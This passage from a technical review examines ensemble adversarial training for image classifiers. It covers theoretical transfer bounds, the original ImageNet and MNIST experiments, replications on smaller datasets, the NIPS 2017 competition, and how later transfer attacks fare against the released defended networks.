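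The problem is worse with an adaptive attacker, who can choose $\mathcal{A}^*$ after the defender has chosen everything else. Even without the weights, the attacker can train a copy of the defended network and try attacks on it until one works. The theorem still holds, but it implies only that a successful attack must have had a large discrepancy.

Tramèr and colleagues showed how easily this can happen by attacking the PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which resists changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They first rotated the digits by 20 degrees, which alone caused errors on fewer than 5% of them, and then ran a multi-step attack. Accuracy fell to 65%, and to below 50% when they also flipped five random pixels per image. The theorem covers such an attacker, because it does not require $\mathcal{A}^*$ to respect the perturbation budget, but the discrepancy would be large and the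 guarantee therefore weak. Tramèr and colleagues say they would prefer guarantees against arbitrary attackers, but they consider these out of reach for ImageNet and rely on experiments instead.

A later bound replaces the distance between attackers with a property of the trained model. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines a model's variation as the largest difference in its internal features that the permitted perturbations can cause, averaged over inputs. If the variation over a new set of perturbations is small, robust performance on the old set carries over to the new one. The defender cannot measure variation over perturbations he has not thought of, so the paper assumes an "expansion function" that limits how much larger the variation can be on the new set than on the old.

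This result compares the worst cases within two sets of permitted perturbations, whereas the attackers in ensemble adversarial training may all have the same budget and differ only in their source models. A network trained on transferred single-step examples is not robust in the worst case even within that budget, so it has little worst-case robustness to carry over to another set of perturbations.

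### Examples made on the network in training

The proof of Theorem 5 assumes that all training examples come from static source models. It leaves out the clean images and the examples made on the network being trained, though Tramèr and colleagues remark that the results "are easily extended" to both. The proof covers only a third of the training data when the mixture uses two static models, and 37.5% when it uses three.

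The remark is correct for the clean images, which come from a fixed distribution that can be added to the list of sources. The examples made on the network itself have no fixed distribution, because every weight update changes them. They also depend on the network whose error the bound is supposed to control. The usual proof first fixes the distributions and then shows that training error is close to true error for all networks in the class at once. Here, the distribution would be different for each network. The state of the network at each update could be treated as a separate source, but training passes over the same images hundreds of times, so the examples at one update are not independent of the weights used to compute them. An extension may exist, but it would need a different proof.

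A simpler solution is to ignore the adversarial examples made on the network itself. The theorem holds for every network in the class, however the defender found it, so the defender can apply it to the static part of the training data alone. If a network gets 5% of all its training examples wrong and a third of them come from static source models, it gets at most 15% of that third wrong. With a discrepancy of 0.25, the limit on the error rate against the new attacker rises from 30% to 40%. The network's own examples then add nothing to the guarantee, but they could hardly add much anyway, because gradient masking can keep the loss on them low.

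### When an example transfers

The domain-adaptation bound treats attackers as arbitrary distributions and uses nothing that is known about how they compute their examples. Two other analyses start from the gradients. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, approximate the target's loss by a linear function near the input. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss and ĝ that of the attacker's source model. If the budget limits the ℓ₂ norm, the ordinary length of the perturbation, then the attacker moves a distance ε along ĝ, and the target's loss rises by

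$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon\, \frac{\hat{g} \cdot g}{\|\hat{g}\|_2} = \varepsilon\, \|g\|_2 \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker achieves ε‖g‖₂, so the cosine is the fraction of the white-box effect that survives the transfer. The two linear classifiers introduced earlier, with weights (2, −1, 3, −2) and (1.5, −1.2, 2.5, −1), have a cosine of 0.98. A perturbation of length 0.2 computed on the first lowers the second's score by 0.65, from 0.55 to about −0.10. A direct attack would lower it by 0.66.

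The formula contains two of the three factors that Demontis and colleagues identify, namely the size of the target's gradient and its alignment with the source's. The third is how much the source model's loss changes when the attacker trains it on a different sample of the same data. If it changes a lot, the attack may exploit a peculiarity of one trained model that the target does not share. They tested this explanation on handwritten digits, photographs of faces and the Android apps of DREBIN. For the digits, they trained target and source models on separate sets of 5,900 images of 8s and 9s, using a simpler and a more complex version of each type of classifier. The simpler one always had smaller gradients. Simpler models also typically made better sources for attacks, because their loss was more stable. This suggests that a defender should also include some simple, strongly regularised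 models among the static sources, although the paper does not test that.

The account has two limits for security data. Gradient sizes are comparable only between classifiers of the same type, so a linear model with larger gradients than a neural network is not necessarily easier to fool. Decision trees have no gradients, so the formula does not apply to them directly.

A linear approximation also leaves out curvature, which is where single-step adversarial training goes wrong. *TRS* (2021) includes it and proves limits on the probability that an example transfers between two models F and G. For an attack that aims at a chosen wrong label, the upper limit is

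$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \;\le\; \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1 + \bar{S}}{2}}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the average losses of the two models on clean data, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss either model gives the attacker's chosen label on any input. B is the greatest length of either model's gradient, and $\bar{S}$ is the highest cosine between the two models' gradients. β limits how fast the gradients can change across inputs, so a small β means a smooth model. The formula holds only when the denominator is positive.

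In an invented example, both clean losses are 0.1, $\ell_{\min}$ = 4, εB = 1 and βε² = 0.2. The limit is 11.1% if the gradients coincide somewhere and 9.6% if they are at right angles everywhere. If the models are ten times less smooth, so that βε² = 2, the limit for gradients at right angles rises to 68%. Different gradients therefore guarantee little unless the models are also smooth, because two decision boundaries can run very close together while the gradients point in unrelated directions. The gradient masking in Kurakin and colleagues' Inception v3 seems to be an example of this.

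*TRS* also proves a lower limit on transfer, which rises as the gradients become more alike. If two models are smooth, accurate and similar enough, some transfer between them is unavoidable. Both limits depend on extreme values over all inputs, which makes them hard to apply to a real network. A single image for which one model already gives the attacker's label substantial probability can make $\ell_{\min}$ so small that the upper limit no longer restricts transfer. The paper uses the theory mainly as a guide for training voting ensembles whose members share few weaknesses.

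### Does a larger pool of source models help?

The number of source models does not appear in either gradient analysis, because both consider only one source and one target. The domain-adaptation bound includes it only as the k in an average. In the example with changes of 0.30 and 0.20, that average is 0.25. If the two classifiers agree on 70% of a third source model's examples, that model adds a change of 0.10 and lowers the average to 0.20. If they agree on 95%, it adds 0.35 and raises the average to 0.28. A new source model therefore improves the guarantee only if it resembles the future attacker more than the present ones do on average.

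An average is never lower than its smallest member, so by this measure a pool is never better than its best source model. The bound of Zhang and colleagues allows unequal weights, and a defender who knew the attacker would put all the weight on the nearest source model, which would reduce the limit in the example from 30% to 25%. The pool's only advantage by this measure is that the defender doesn't need to know which model is nearest.

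However, the formula undervalues variety because it averages the absolute changes. If the two classifiers agree on 80% of one source's examples, 40% of another's, and 60% of the future attacker's, both changes are 0.20, and so is their average. Yet when the two sources are mixed in equal parts, the classifiers agree on 60% of the examples, the same as for the attacker. A bound that treated the whole training set as one distribution would reflect this, since it would compare the attacker with the mixture, which can be closer to the attacker than any single source is.

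The linear approximation of Demontis and colleagues suggests the same thing. Suppose training has stopped the network's loss from rising along the perturbation from one static source model. If a future perturbation has length 1, with a component of 0.6 in that direction and 0.8 at right angles to it, only the second component can still raise the loss. Adding a source model whose perturbation points along that component would remove the remaining danger, while adding one that nearly repeats the first would remove almost none. On this account, the benefit depends on how much the sources differ and should decline as more are added. In the 2017 experiments, the third static model, whose design combines those of the first two, brought a small gain. This fits the account, but only loosely, because adding that model also left fewer examples made on the network being trained.

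If variety matters, it helps to know which models differ most in their weaknesses. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, ran PGD on 69 ImageNet networks of similar accuracy and measured how often the examples transferred between each pair. The basic type of architecture (convolutional network, transformer or MLP-Mixer) explained more of the differences in transfer than any other design choice. The form of the input layer also mattered, while more efficient variants of convolution made little difference. On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues used only convolutional networks as static source models and held-out models, so an attacker with a transformer would probably differ more from those source models than any attacker they tested.

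## Controlled image experiments with held-out models

The case for ensemble adversarial training rests on experiments with held-out models. Tramèr and colleagues found clear gains in such experiments on ImageNet and MNIST. Other researchers later tested the method on smaller colour images and found that it often did no better than standard single-step adversarial training.

### The ImageNet experiment

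The experiment compared four versions of Inception v3 and three of Inception ResNet v2. One version of each design was trained only on clean images, one with standard single-step adversarial training, and the rest with ensemble adversarial training. The held-out models were Inception v4, a 50-layer ResNet v1 and a 101-layer ResNet v2, none of which had a defence.

Tramèr and colleagues ran five attacks (Step-LL, R+Step-LL, FGSM, a multi-step version of FGSM, and PGD) on each of the three held-out models and on all three together, for a total of 20 transfer attacks. Each attack altered 10,000 random test images with ε = 16/256. The table gives top-1 error rates, the percentage of images for which the network's highest-scoring class is wrong. The last column gives the highest of the 20 transfer error rates.

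| Network and training | Static source models | Clean images | White-box Step-LL | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | – | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3, standard adversarial | none | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial | Inception v3, ResNet v2 (50) | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial | the same two and Inception ResNet v2 | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
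| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | – | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2, standard adversarial | none | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial | Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2 | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

With two static source models, the worst transfer error of Inception v3 fell from 40.8% to 34.0%. Most of the remaining error does not come from the attack, since the network also misclassifies 23.6% of clean images. The worst attack added 10.4 points to the clean error, compared with 18.8 points after standard adversarial training. For Inception ResNet v2, the added error fell from 14.7 to 6.8 points. The method therefore roughly halved the added error, while clean error rose by 1.6 points for Inception v3 and 0.4 points for Inception ResNet v2. The top-5 measure counts an error only if the right class is missing from the network's five best guesses. By this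 measure, the worst transfer error fell from 17.4% to 11.2% for Inception v3 and from 11.7% to 7.9% for Inception ResNet v2.

FGSM was the most successful attack. The multi-step and random-step attacks transferred less often, and attacking all three held-out models together worked no better than attacking them one at a time. Smaller perturbation budgets gave similar results. Tramèr and colleagues also report similar results from attacking both ensemble-trained versions of Inception v3 with examples from an ordinary Inception ResNet v2. That model belongs to the larger pool of static source models, so this is a held-out test only for the network trained with the smaller pool.

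The "worst" figure is the model's error rate when one attack is applied to every image. It leaves out images that the model classifies correctly under this attack but misclassifies under one of the other 19. An attacker who can submit several altered versions of the same image would therefore succeed at a higher rate than the one in the table.

### Decoupling or diversity

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit comes from decoupling the attack from the network being trained, and that more diverse perturbations help only marginally. Their evidence is that adding a third static source model lowered Inception v3's worst transfer error by only 0.6 points and raised its white-box Step-LL error by 13.3 points. With 10,000 test images, each error rate is uncertain by about 0.9 points either way, so the 0.6-point drop could be due to chance.

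This is decent evidence that the third model added little. It is weaker evidence for decoupling, because the first two static models were added together. The drop from 40.8% to 34.0% combines the effect of having any outside source with the effect of having two different ones, and no ImageNet run used a single static model to separate these effects. Adding the third model also reduced the number of examples made on the network itself. The researchers attribute the higher white-box error to this reduction, which may also have affected the transfer result.

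### MNIST, architecture by architecture

In the MNIST experiments, Tramèr and colleagues used four small architectures. A, B and C are convolutional networks, and D is fully connected. B also randomly drops input pixels during training. For each architecture, they trained one network with standard adversarial training, one with a single static source model of the same architecture, and one with three static source models (A, C and D, or B, C and D).

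They tested every network with 12 transfer attacks: FGSM, its multi-step version and PGD, each computed on newly trained copies of A, B, C and D. The budget was 0.3. The caption of their results table gives 16, apparently a mistake carried over from ImageNet. The table shows the worst error rate over the 12 attacks in per cent, with the average in brackets.

| Architecture | Standard adversarial training | One static source | Three static sources |
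|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.8 (7.7) | 6.6 (5.2) | 6.5 (4.3) |
| B | 8.9 (5.5) | 6.8 (5.3) | 8.8 (5.1) |
| C | 29.3 (18.7) | 17.2 (10.7) | 14.5 (8.4) |
| D | 32.5 (23.5) | 38.6 (28.0) | 29.8 (15.6) |

The results for A and C fit the decoupling account well. A static copy of the same architecture adds little variety, yet it produced nearly all of the improvement in A's worst error and 12.1 of the 14.8 points in C's. B had less to gain because dropping pixels had already limited its gradient masking. Dropping pixels is not a general substitute for static source models, since it helped the other three architectures only marginally and earlier work had found that it considerably reduces accuracy on ImageNet.

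D's results contradict the account. With one static source, its worst error rose from 32.5% to 38.6% and its average error from 23.5% to 28.0%. Tramèr and colleagues name only B as an exception to the general improvement and do not discuss this result. One possible explanation is that D stays close to linear and had suffered less from gradient masking, so decoupling could do little to help. With three static sources, its average error fell to 15.6%, well below that of standard adversarial training, so variety seems to have mattered more than decoupling for this architecture.

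But the comparison between one and three sources is not quite fair. When D trains with a static copy of itself, 3 of the 12 test attacks come from an architecture used in training, compared with 9 of the 12 when it trains with three static sources. The test models have new random seeds, but networks of the same architecture tend to share weaknesses, so some of the improvement may come from this overlap. The paper reports that robustness also increased against the fourth, held-out architecture, but gives no separate figures.

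Decoupling also evidently left some gradient masking in place. With one static source, C misclassified only 1.9% of white-box FGSM examples but up to 17.2% of transferred ones. There is only one figure for each setting, with no measure of how much it would vary between training runs.

### Attackers that the held-out models do not represent

The ImageNet test covers a fairly narrow range of attackers. The held-out Inception v4 is related to the static Inception v3, and the two held-out ResNets are related to the static ResNet. All of these models were trained on the same images as the defended network. This makes the test harder in one respect, since Tramèr and colleagues point out that their definition of a black-box attacker does not include access to the target's training data. But the test does not show how well the defence would work against attacks made on models with different training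 data or other kinds of architecture, such as transformers.

The held-out models also had no defence, although an attacker can use a defended copy as the source. Tramèr and colleagues' results for standard adversarial training suggest that this could matter. With R+Step-LL, examples from an adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 gave the adversarially trained Inception v3 an error rate of 34.0%, compared with at most 31.4% for examples from undefended networks. With plain Step-LL, the defended source had no such advantage. For ensemble adversarial training, they report only that the Inception v3 trained with two static sources withstood examples from the version trained with three.

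*Defense That Attacks* (2025) found a stronger effect. It used examples from each group of four source models to attack eight targets on a benchmark of 2,000 images, with a budget of 16. Examples from adversarially trained sources lowered accuracy more than examples from ordinary ones, whether or not the target had adversarial training. Defended targets that withstood examples from ordinary sources were vulnerable to those from adversarially trained sources.

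*A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) shows the same weakness in a variant of ensemble adversarial training. The adversarial examples in this variant include both PGD and single-step ones, and all come from one undefended static model. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR10 in per cent, with ε = 8/256. Both source models for the transfer attacks have the target's architecture but a different random seed.

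| Training of the target | Clean images | PGD from an ordinary source | PGD from a PGD-trained source | White-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6 | 22.9 | 75.1 | 1.3 |
| One static source | 87.2 | 85.2 | 67.4 | 11.4 |
| PGD | 75.3 | 74.2 | 55.7 | 41.2 |

When the adversarial examples come from an ordinary model, the defended network's accuracy falls only two points below its clean level. When they come from a PGD-trained model, the defended network does worse than an undefended one. Its lower clean accuracy explains only part of the gap, because the attack lowers its accuracy by 19.8 points and the undefended network's by 16.5. A test that uses only undefended held-out models would not reveal this weakness. The result comes from a variant with a single static model, so a larger pool with some defended members might do better.

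The method gave little protection against white-box multi-step and random-step attacks. More encouragingly, when Tramèr and colleagues repeated their search for independent adversarial directions on the Inception v3 trained with two static source models, they found many such directions for only a small fraction of images.

The variant in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* is a more extreme case on MNIST. The network classified at least 88% of examples correctly under every transfer attack but none under white-box PGD, so an attacker who obtains the weights of such a network can defeat it.

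### Replications on smaller images

Song, Wang and colleagues (2018) used ensemble adversarial training as a baseline for their own method in *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation*. They trained a small convolutional network with two static source models, then attacked it with examples made on one held-out model by four attack algorithms. The data sets were Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). The table gives accuracy in per cent, first after standard single-step adversarial training and then after ensemble adversarial training. The transfer column shows the lowest accuracy under the four attacks.

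| Data set and budget | Clean images | Worst transfer attack | White-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 90.9 → 90.8 | 79.8 → 78.8 | 7.4 → 4.3 |
| SVHN, 0.02 | 86.6 → 88.6 | 78.7 → 80.2 | 44.4 → 34.4 |
| CIFAR10, 4/255 | 86.2 → 86.0 | 80.3 → 79.8 | 49.5 → 43.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 4/255 | 58.7 → 59.1 | 53.0 → 51.9 | 18.0 → 13.5 |

Accuracy against the worst transfer attack rose only on SVHN, where it rose less than accuracy on clean images. Accuracy against white-box attacks fell on all four data sets.

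The white-box results help explain why the ImageNet result did not recur. On CIFAR10, the network with standard adversarial training had an accuracy of 52.4% under FGSM and 49.5% under PGD. With so small a gap, its gradient can't have been badly masked, so adding static source models had little to correct. The perturbation budget was only a quarter of the one used on ImageNet, which may be why serious masking did not appear. It did appear on Fashion-MNIST, where the standard network's accuracy was 88.8% under FGSM but 7.4% under PGD. Ensemble adversarial training did not fix it, with an accuracy of 89.0% under FGSM and 4.3% under PGD.

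A comparison of the two methods is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the baseline has collapsed. Wong and colleagues check for collapse by running five-step PGD on a single training batch at the end of each epoch, which takes little time. Song and colleagues also say that they tuned their networks only enough to make them work, and researchers have less reason to tune a method fully when they use it as a baseline. Song and colleagues' results show that the benefit is not automatic, but they don't overturn the ImageNet finding, which concerns much larger networks and a network whose gradient was known to be masked.

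A single-step baseline with almost no white-box robustness can still do well against transferred examples. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) reports that a CIFAR10 network trained on FGSM examples with ε = 8/255 had 0.09% accuracy under white-box PGD, but 76–87% under attacks transferred from two undefended networks. On the same transferred attacks, a PGD-trained network scored 78–80% and an undefended one 29–48%. High transfer accuracy after ensemble adversarial training therefore does not prove that the static source models contributed anything. Judging their contribution requires a comparison with standard single-step training on the same data, as in the ImageNet experiment.

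### Changing the sources and keeping the shares fixed

One can isolate the effect of diversity by changing which static source models are used while keeping their number constant. Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018) did this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in *Gray-box Adversarial Training*. On CIFAR-10, they trained a 34-layer ResNet three times, each time with a different pair of static models. One pair was two ResNets, and the other two each combined one of those ResNets with VGG-16, an older convolutional design. The expected share of examples made on the network being trained was the same in all three runs.

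They attacked each finished network with FGSM examples made on versions of a network saved after every epoch, and reported the lowest accuracy across these versions. At ε = 8/255, it was 54.0% with the two ResNets and 56.1% and 55.2% with the mixed pairs. At 16/255, it was 31.0%, 34.8% and 32.3%, while at 2/255 the two ResNets did slightly better than the mixed pairs. On CIFAR-100, the three pairs differed by less than two points at every ε. A more varied pair thus raised accuracy by four points at most, and only against large perturbations. This agrees with Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion about diversity, although the pairs could not differ very much because all of them consisted of convolutional networks.

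On the same measure, standard adversarial training did better than ensemble adversarial training on CIFAR-100 at every budget, with 44.0% against 35.7–37.4% at 8/255. Vivek and colleagues present this as a weakness of ensemble adversarial training, but the test may favour standard adversarial training. If the saved versions come from the defended network's own training run, they resemble the models that supplied all of the adversarial examples in standard adversarial training but only a third of those in ensemble adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training seems to have used a smaller ResNet, so the two methods are not directly comparable.

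Vivek and colleagues also made examples on partly trained versions of the held-out model. On CIFAR-100, the examples made on versions from early in training lowered the defended network's accuracy by 15–20%. Any attacker who trains a local model produces such versions in the process. The static source models and the held-out models in the 2017 experiments were all fully trained, so neither the training data nor the tests included examples made on partly trained models.

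The number of source models had a much larger effect in a recent experiment on deepfakes, images in which software has replaced or altered a person's face. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, trained five detectors of different designs on 80% clean and 20% adversarial images. In one setting, all the adversarial images came from a single model with the detector's own architecture, and in the other, they came from several architectures in equal parts. As in the ImageNet experiment, the adversarial share stayed fixed while the number of sources changed. But here the researchers made the adversarial images in advance, so the comparison isn't confused by examples made on the network being trained.

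The table shows the percentage success rates of three attacks when the attacker's model had a different architecture from the target. The FPBA attack alters both the pixels and the frequency patterns that some detectors rely on.

| Attack used in training and testing | No adversarial training | One source architecture | Several source architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 89.8 | 34.2 | 14.4 |
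| FGSM | 56.5 | 37.1 | 25.1 |
| FPBA | 59.9 | 44.3 | 25.9 |

Using several sources reduced the attack success rate by a further 12 to 20 points and barely changed the detectors' performance on clean images. Diversity had a larger effect here than in the other experiments, but the tests differ. Serrano and colleagues made their test examples on the same five clean-trained detectors that seem to have supplied the training examples. A detector trained with several sources had therefore already trained on examples from the attacker's model, while a detector trained with one source had not. The experiment shows that including the attacker's model in training helps a lot, which is useful to a defender who can guess what attackers will use. It does not measure robustness to a model outside the pool.

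The advantage also shrank when Serrano and colleagues tested the detectors on a second collection of deepfakes, made with a different face-swapping method. PGD examples from other architectures succeeded 66.7% of the time without adversarial training, 59.9% with one source and 54.1% with several. For FGSM, adversarial training raised the success rate from 49.2% to 66.0% with one source and to 55.7% with several. Testing with examples from a sixth detector, used only for that purpose, would show how much of the improvement on the original data extends to an unfamiliar model.

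## An open competition and later attacks on the released models

Tramèr and colleagues chose the attacks and the held-out models for their experiments. Other researchers have since attacked the same networks with their own methods, first in a public competition in 2017 and then in papers on transfer attacks.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

In 2017, the machine learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS) hosted a competition on adversarial examples. Teams in the attack track submitted programs that altered images within an ℓ∞ limit and could not query the defences. The organisers ran all the attacks on part of the ImageNet test set and scored each defence by its average accuracy on all the altered images.

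The Inception ResNet v2 that Tramèr and colleagues had trained with two static source models served as a baseline defence in the competition. It came first among 70 submissions in the first development round, scoring 95.3% against 89.9% for the second-placed defence. Its accuracy on the clean images was 97.9%, so the attacks lowered its accuracy by only 2.6 points on average. Because the organisers had deliberately picked easy images, the score is a poor guide to the network's accuracy in general use.

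After this round, Tramèr and colleagues released the network, so other teams could compute white-box attacks on it. Most of the top entries in the final round built on it. The winning team, liaofz, used a new denoising technique and also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% under some attacks. Such a failure may barely lower the average. For example, a defence with 96.1% accuracy under 99 attacks and 11.8% under one more of equal size would still average 95.3%. The second-placed team, cihangxie, resized and padded each image at random before passing it to the released network, and scored 92.4%.

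A third team, rafaelmm, also altered images at random before passing them to the released network. It had the highest worst-case accuracy, with at least 53.6% under every submitted attack, including those computed on the released weights. Those attacks, however, targeted the network without the random alteration. An adaptive attacker would average the gradient over many random alterations and probably do better. The result also does not separate the effect of randomisation from that of ensemble adversarial training. That would require testing an ordinary network with the same random alterations.

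This account of the competition comes from the designers of the defence. One of them, Kurakin, is also the first author of the competition paper they cite.

### Why later attacks transfer better

Multi-step attacks transferred poorly in 2017 because they fit the perturbation closely to the source model. Later attacks keep the many steps but make each one depend less on that model's peculiarities. The momentum attack (MI-FGSM, 2018) does this by adding up the gradients from all steps so far:

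$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(h(x^t), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(h(x^t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

The factor μ sets how much of the earlier gradients to keep. Suppose μ = 1 and the scaled gradients for one pixel are 4, 3 and −2 over three steps. The plain attack reverses direction at the third step, while the momentum attack continues in the same direction because its running totals, 4, 7 and 5, are all positive. With a budget of 16 levels and ten steps of 1.6 levels each, a pixel reaches the limit only if all ten steps go the same way.

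Input diversity (DIM, 2019) resizes and pads the image at random before each gradient computation. The perturbation then has to work on many versions of the image, so it depends less on how the source model responds to exact pixel positions. Cihang Xie led the work on this attack, and his team had come second in the competition with random resizing and padding. Translation invariance (TIM, 2019) optimises the perturbation to work on shifted copies of the image. It smooths the gradient over neighbouring pixels instead of processing each copy, which saves computation.

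*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared these attacks under identical conditions, with a ResNet-50 as the source model and ε = 16/255. The plain multi-step attack fooled an undefended Inception v3 on 17.7% of images. Momentum raised this to 37.4%, and momentum with input diversity raised it to 57.1%. Adding translation invariance to momentum made little difference on this network (38.9%), but it helped against defences. It raised the success rate from 13.3% to 32.3% against DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model before classification.

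Many newer attacks look for an adversarial example in a flat region, where the source model's loss stays high if the image changes slightly. The target's loss surface is similar to the source's but not identical, so an example from a flat region is more likely to transfer than one on a narrow peak. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Adversarial Flatness Attack (AFA), which samples 20 random points around the current image at each of ten steps and computes four gradients near each point. This takes 800 gradient computations per image, compared with one for the FGSM attack that transferred best in the 2017 tests.

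### Success rates on the released networks

The networks from the ImageNet experiment have become standard targets for such attacks. Most papers write Inc-v3ens3 and Inc-v3ens4 for the Inception v3 networks with two and three static source models, and IncRes-v2ens for the Inception ResNet v2 network. 1,000 images from the competition have become a common test set.

Zhang and colleagues used these images to compare AFA with six other attacks. The table shows the success rates of five of the seven attacks, in per cent. The source model was an undefended Inception v4, and ε was 16/255. GI-MI is a variant of the momentum attack that takes several large trial steps to build up momentum before the actual attack. RAP, NCS and PGN each look for flat regions in a different way. The column for standard adversarial training shows results for an Inception v3 that the paper marks only with an asterisk.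 This model appears to be the network of Kurakin and colleagues.

| Attack | Inception v3, undefended | Inception v3, standard adversarial training | Inc-v3ens3 | Inc-v3ens4 | Inception ResNet v2, undefended | IncRes-v2ens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GI-MI | 71.4 | 28.4 | 20.3 | 18.9 | 60.0 | 10.5 |
| RAP | 78.0 | 31.9 | 18.2 | 17.0 | 70.6 | 7.8 |
| NCS | 86.2 | 53.4 | 54.5 | 54.8 | 81.8 | 40.4 |
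| PGN | 91.5 | 64.8 | 67.3 | 64.6 | 87.8 | 48.2 |
| AFA | 95.9 | 73.2 | 75.1 | 75.3 | 93.7 | 57.1 |

The defence still works about as well against GI-MI as it did in the 2017 experiments. AFA, however, makes IncRes-v2ens misclassify more than half of the images, although the model made few mistakes on the competition's clean images. In the original experiment, which used nearly the same budget and harder images, the strongest transfer attack raised the model's error rate only from 20.2% to 27.0%. The robustness Tramèr and colleagues measured therefore did not extend to stronger transfer attacks. The training still helps, since AFA fools the undefended version of the same network on 93.7% of images.

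The comparison with standard adversarial training is less favourable. Inc-v3ens3 and Inc-v3ens4 are clearly more robust than the network with standard adversarial training under GI-MI and RAP, but no better under the three strongest attacks in the table. Ensemble adversarial training corrected a weakness to single-step transfer attacks, but newer attacks succeed about equally often whether or not a network has that weakness.

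The third static source model also made no clear difference. Across the seven attacks and four source models in the paper, the success rates on Inc-v3ens3 and Inc-v3ens4 never differed by more than 3.1 percentage points, a gap that could arise by chance with 1,000 images. This supports the earlier finding by Tramèr and colleagues that the third model added little.

AFA can succeed even when the design of its source model was used in the defender's training. Inception v3 was in the pool of static source models for all three networks, yet AFA examples computed on it succeeded on 73.0% of images against Inc-v3ens3, 73.2% against Inc-v3ens4 and 50.9% against IncRes-v2ens. The attacker may have used a different copy of Inception v3 from the one used in training. The training included only Step-LL adversarial examples from this design, so a new attack algorithm was enough to defeat the networks.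 This is consistent with the domain-adaptation bound, which treats a new algorithm as a new attacker.

A high success rate against undefended networks does not guarantee one against defended networks. RAP beat GI-MI on both undefended targets in the table but did slightly worse on all three ensemble-trained networks. The ranking of the attacks also calls for some caution, because Zhang and colleagues designed the winner and switched off the image transformations normally included in two rival attacks. They did this to compare the underlying gradient methods on equal terms, but an attacker would leave the transformations on.

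### Attacks from several source models at half the budget

An attacker can also compute one example on several source models at once. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, did this with two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and Inception v3) and two small transformers (ViT-T and DeiT-T). They observed that convolutional networks and transformers tend to rely on different parts of an image. Their attack, NAMEA, therefore computes one set of gradients on the whole image and another on a copy in which random noise covers the areas that matter most to the source model. It combines the two sets so that the perturbation also disturbs areas that a different kind of network may rely on.

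The table gives success rates in per cent at ε = 8/255, half the maximum perturbation in the AFA experiment. Every attack uses momentum and input diversity. The plain version averages the source models' predictions, AdaEA gives more weight to models whose gradients transfer well to the others, and SMER attacks the models one at a time with learned weights.

| Attack | Inception v3, standard adversarial training | Inc-v3ens3 | Inc-v3ens4 | Inception ResNet v2, undefended | IncRes-v2ens |
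|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 75.1 | 49.3 | 48.9 | 65.5 | 56.3 |
| AdaEA | 73.5 | 43.2 | 43.5 | 64.3 | 54.1 |
| SMER | 80.0 | 60.8 | 60.4 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| NAMEA | 83.7 | 66.2 | 66.3 | 79.0 | 68.9 |

Even the plain combination of momentum, input diversity and four source models now fools the released networks on about half of the images. These results differ from those for AFA in two ways. Inc-v3ens3 and Inc-v3ens4 are far more robust here than the network with standard adversarial training, even under the strongest attack. IncRes-v2ens, the most robust of the three released networks against AFA, is the least robust here, only about ten points better than its undefended version.

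The test images may explain part of the disagreement. Zou and colleagues drew one random ImageNet image from each of the 1,000 classes, and the released networks misclassify 20–24% of such images without an attack. If every wrong answer counts as a success, these errors make up a large part of the rates in the table, but they add very little on the easy competition images. The difference in source models may also matter, since two of the four are transformers. In both experiments, modern attacks often succeed against the released networks, but the results do not establish how much ensemble adversarial training adds to standard adversarial training.

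### The same attack with very different success rates

AdaEA's success rate depends heavily on the test. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023) introduced the attack in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* and tested it on CIFAR10 versions of the same three defended designs. They used the same four source architectures and the same perturbation budget of 8/255 as Zou and colleagues later used. With input diversity, AdaEA succeeded on 2.3–2.5% of images, compared with 43–54% in Zou and colleagues' test on ImageNet.

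The targets in the two papers share their names but cannot be the same networks, because the released ones sort images into ImageNet's classes. The data set and the number and size of the attack steps also differed, so the papers' results don't show that AdaEA became about twenty times more effective. The figures in the 2023 paper's table are more plausibly the attack's success rates, since the text and the highlighting of the best results treat them that way. The table is headed "robust accuracy", however, and read as robust accuracy, a figure of 2.5% would mean that the defence had failed almost completely.

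### The 2026 transferability benchmark

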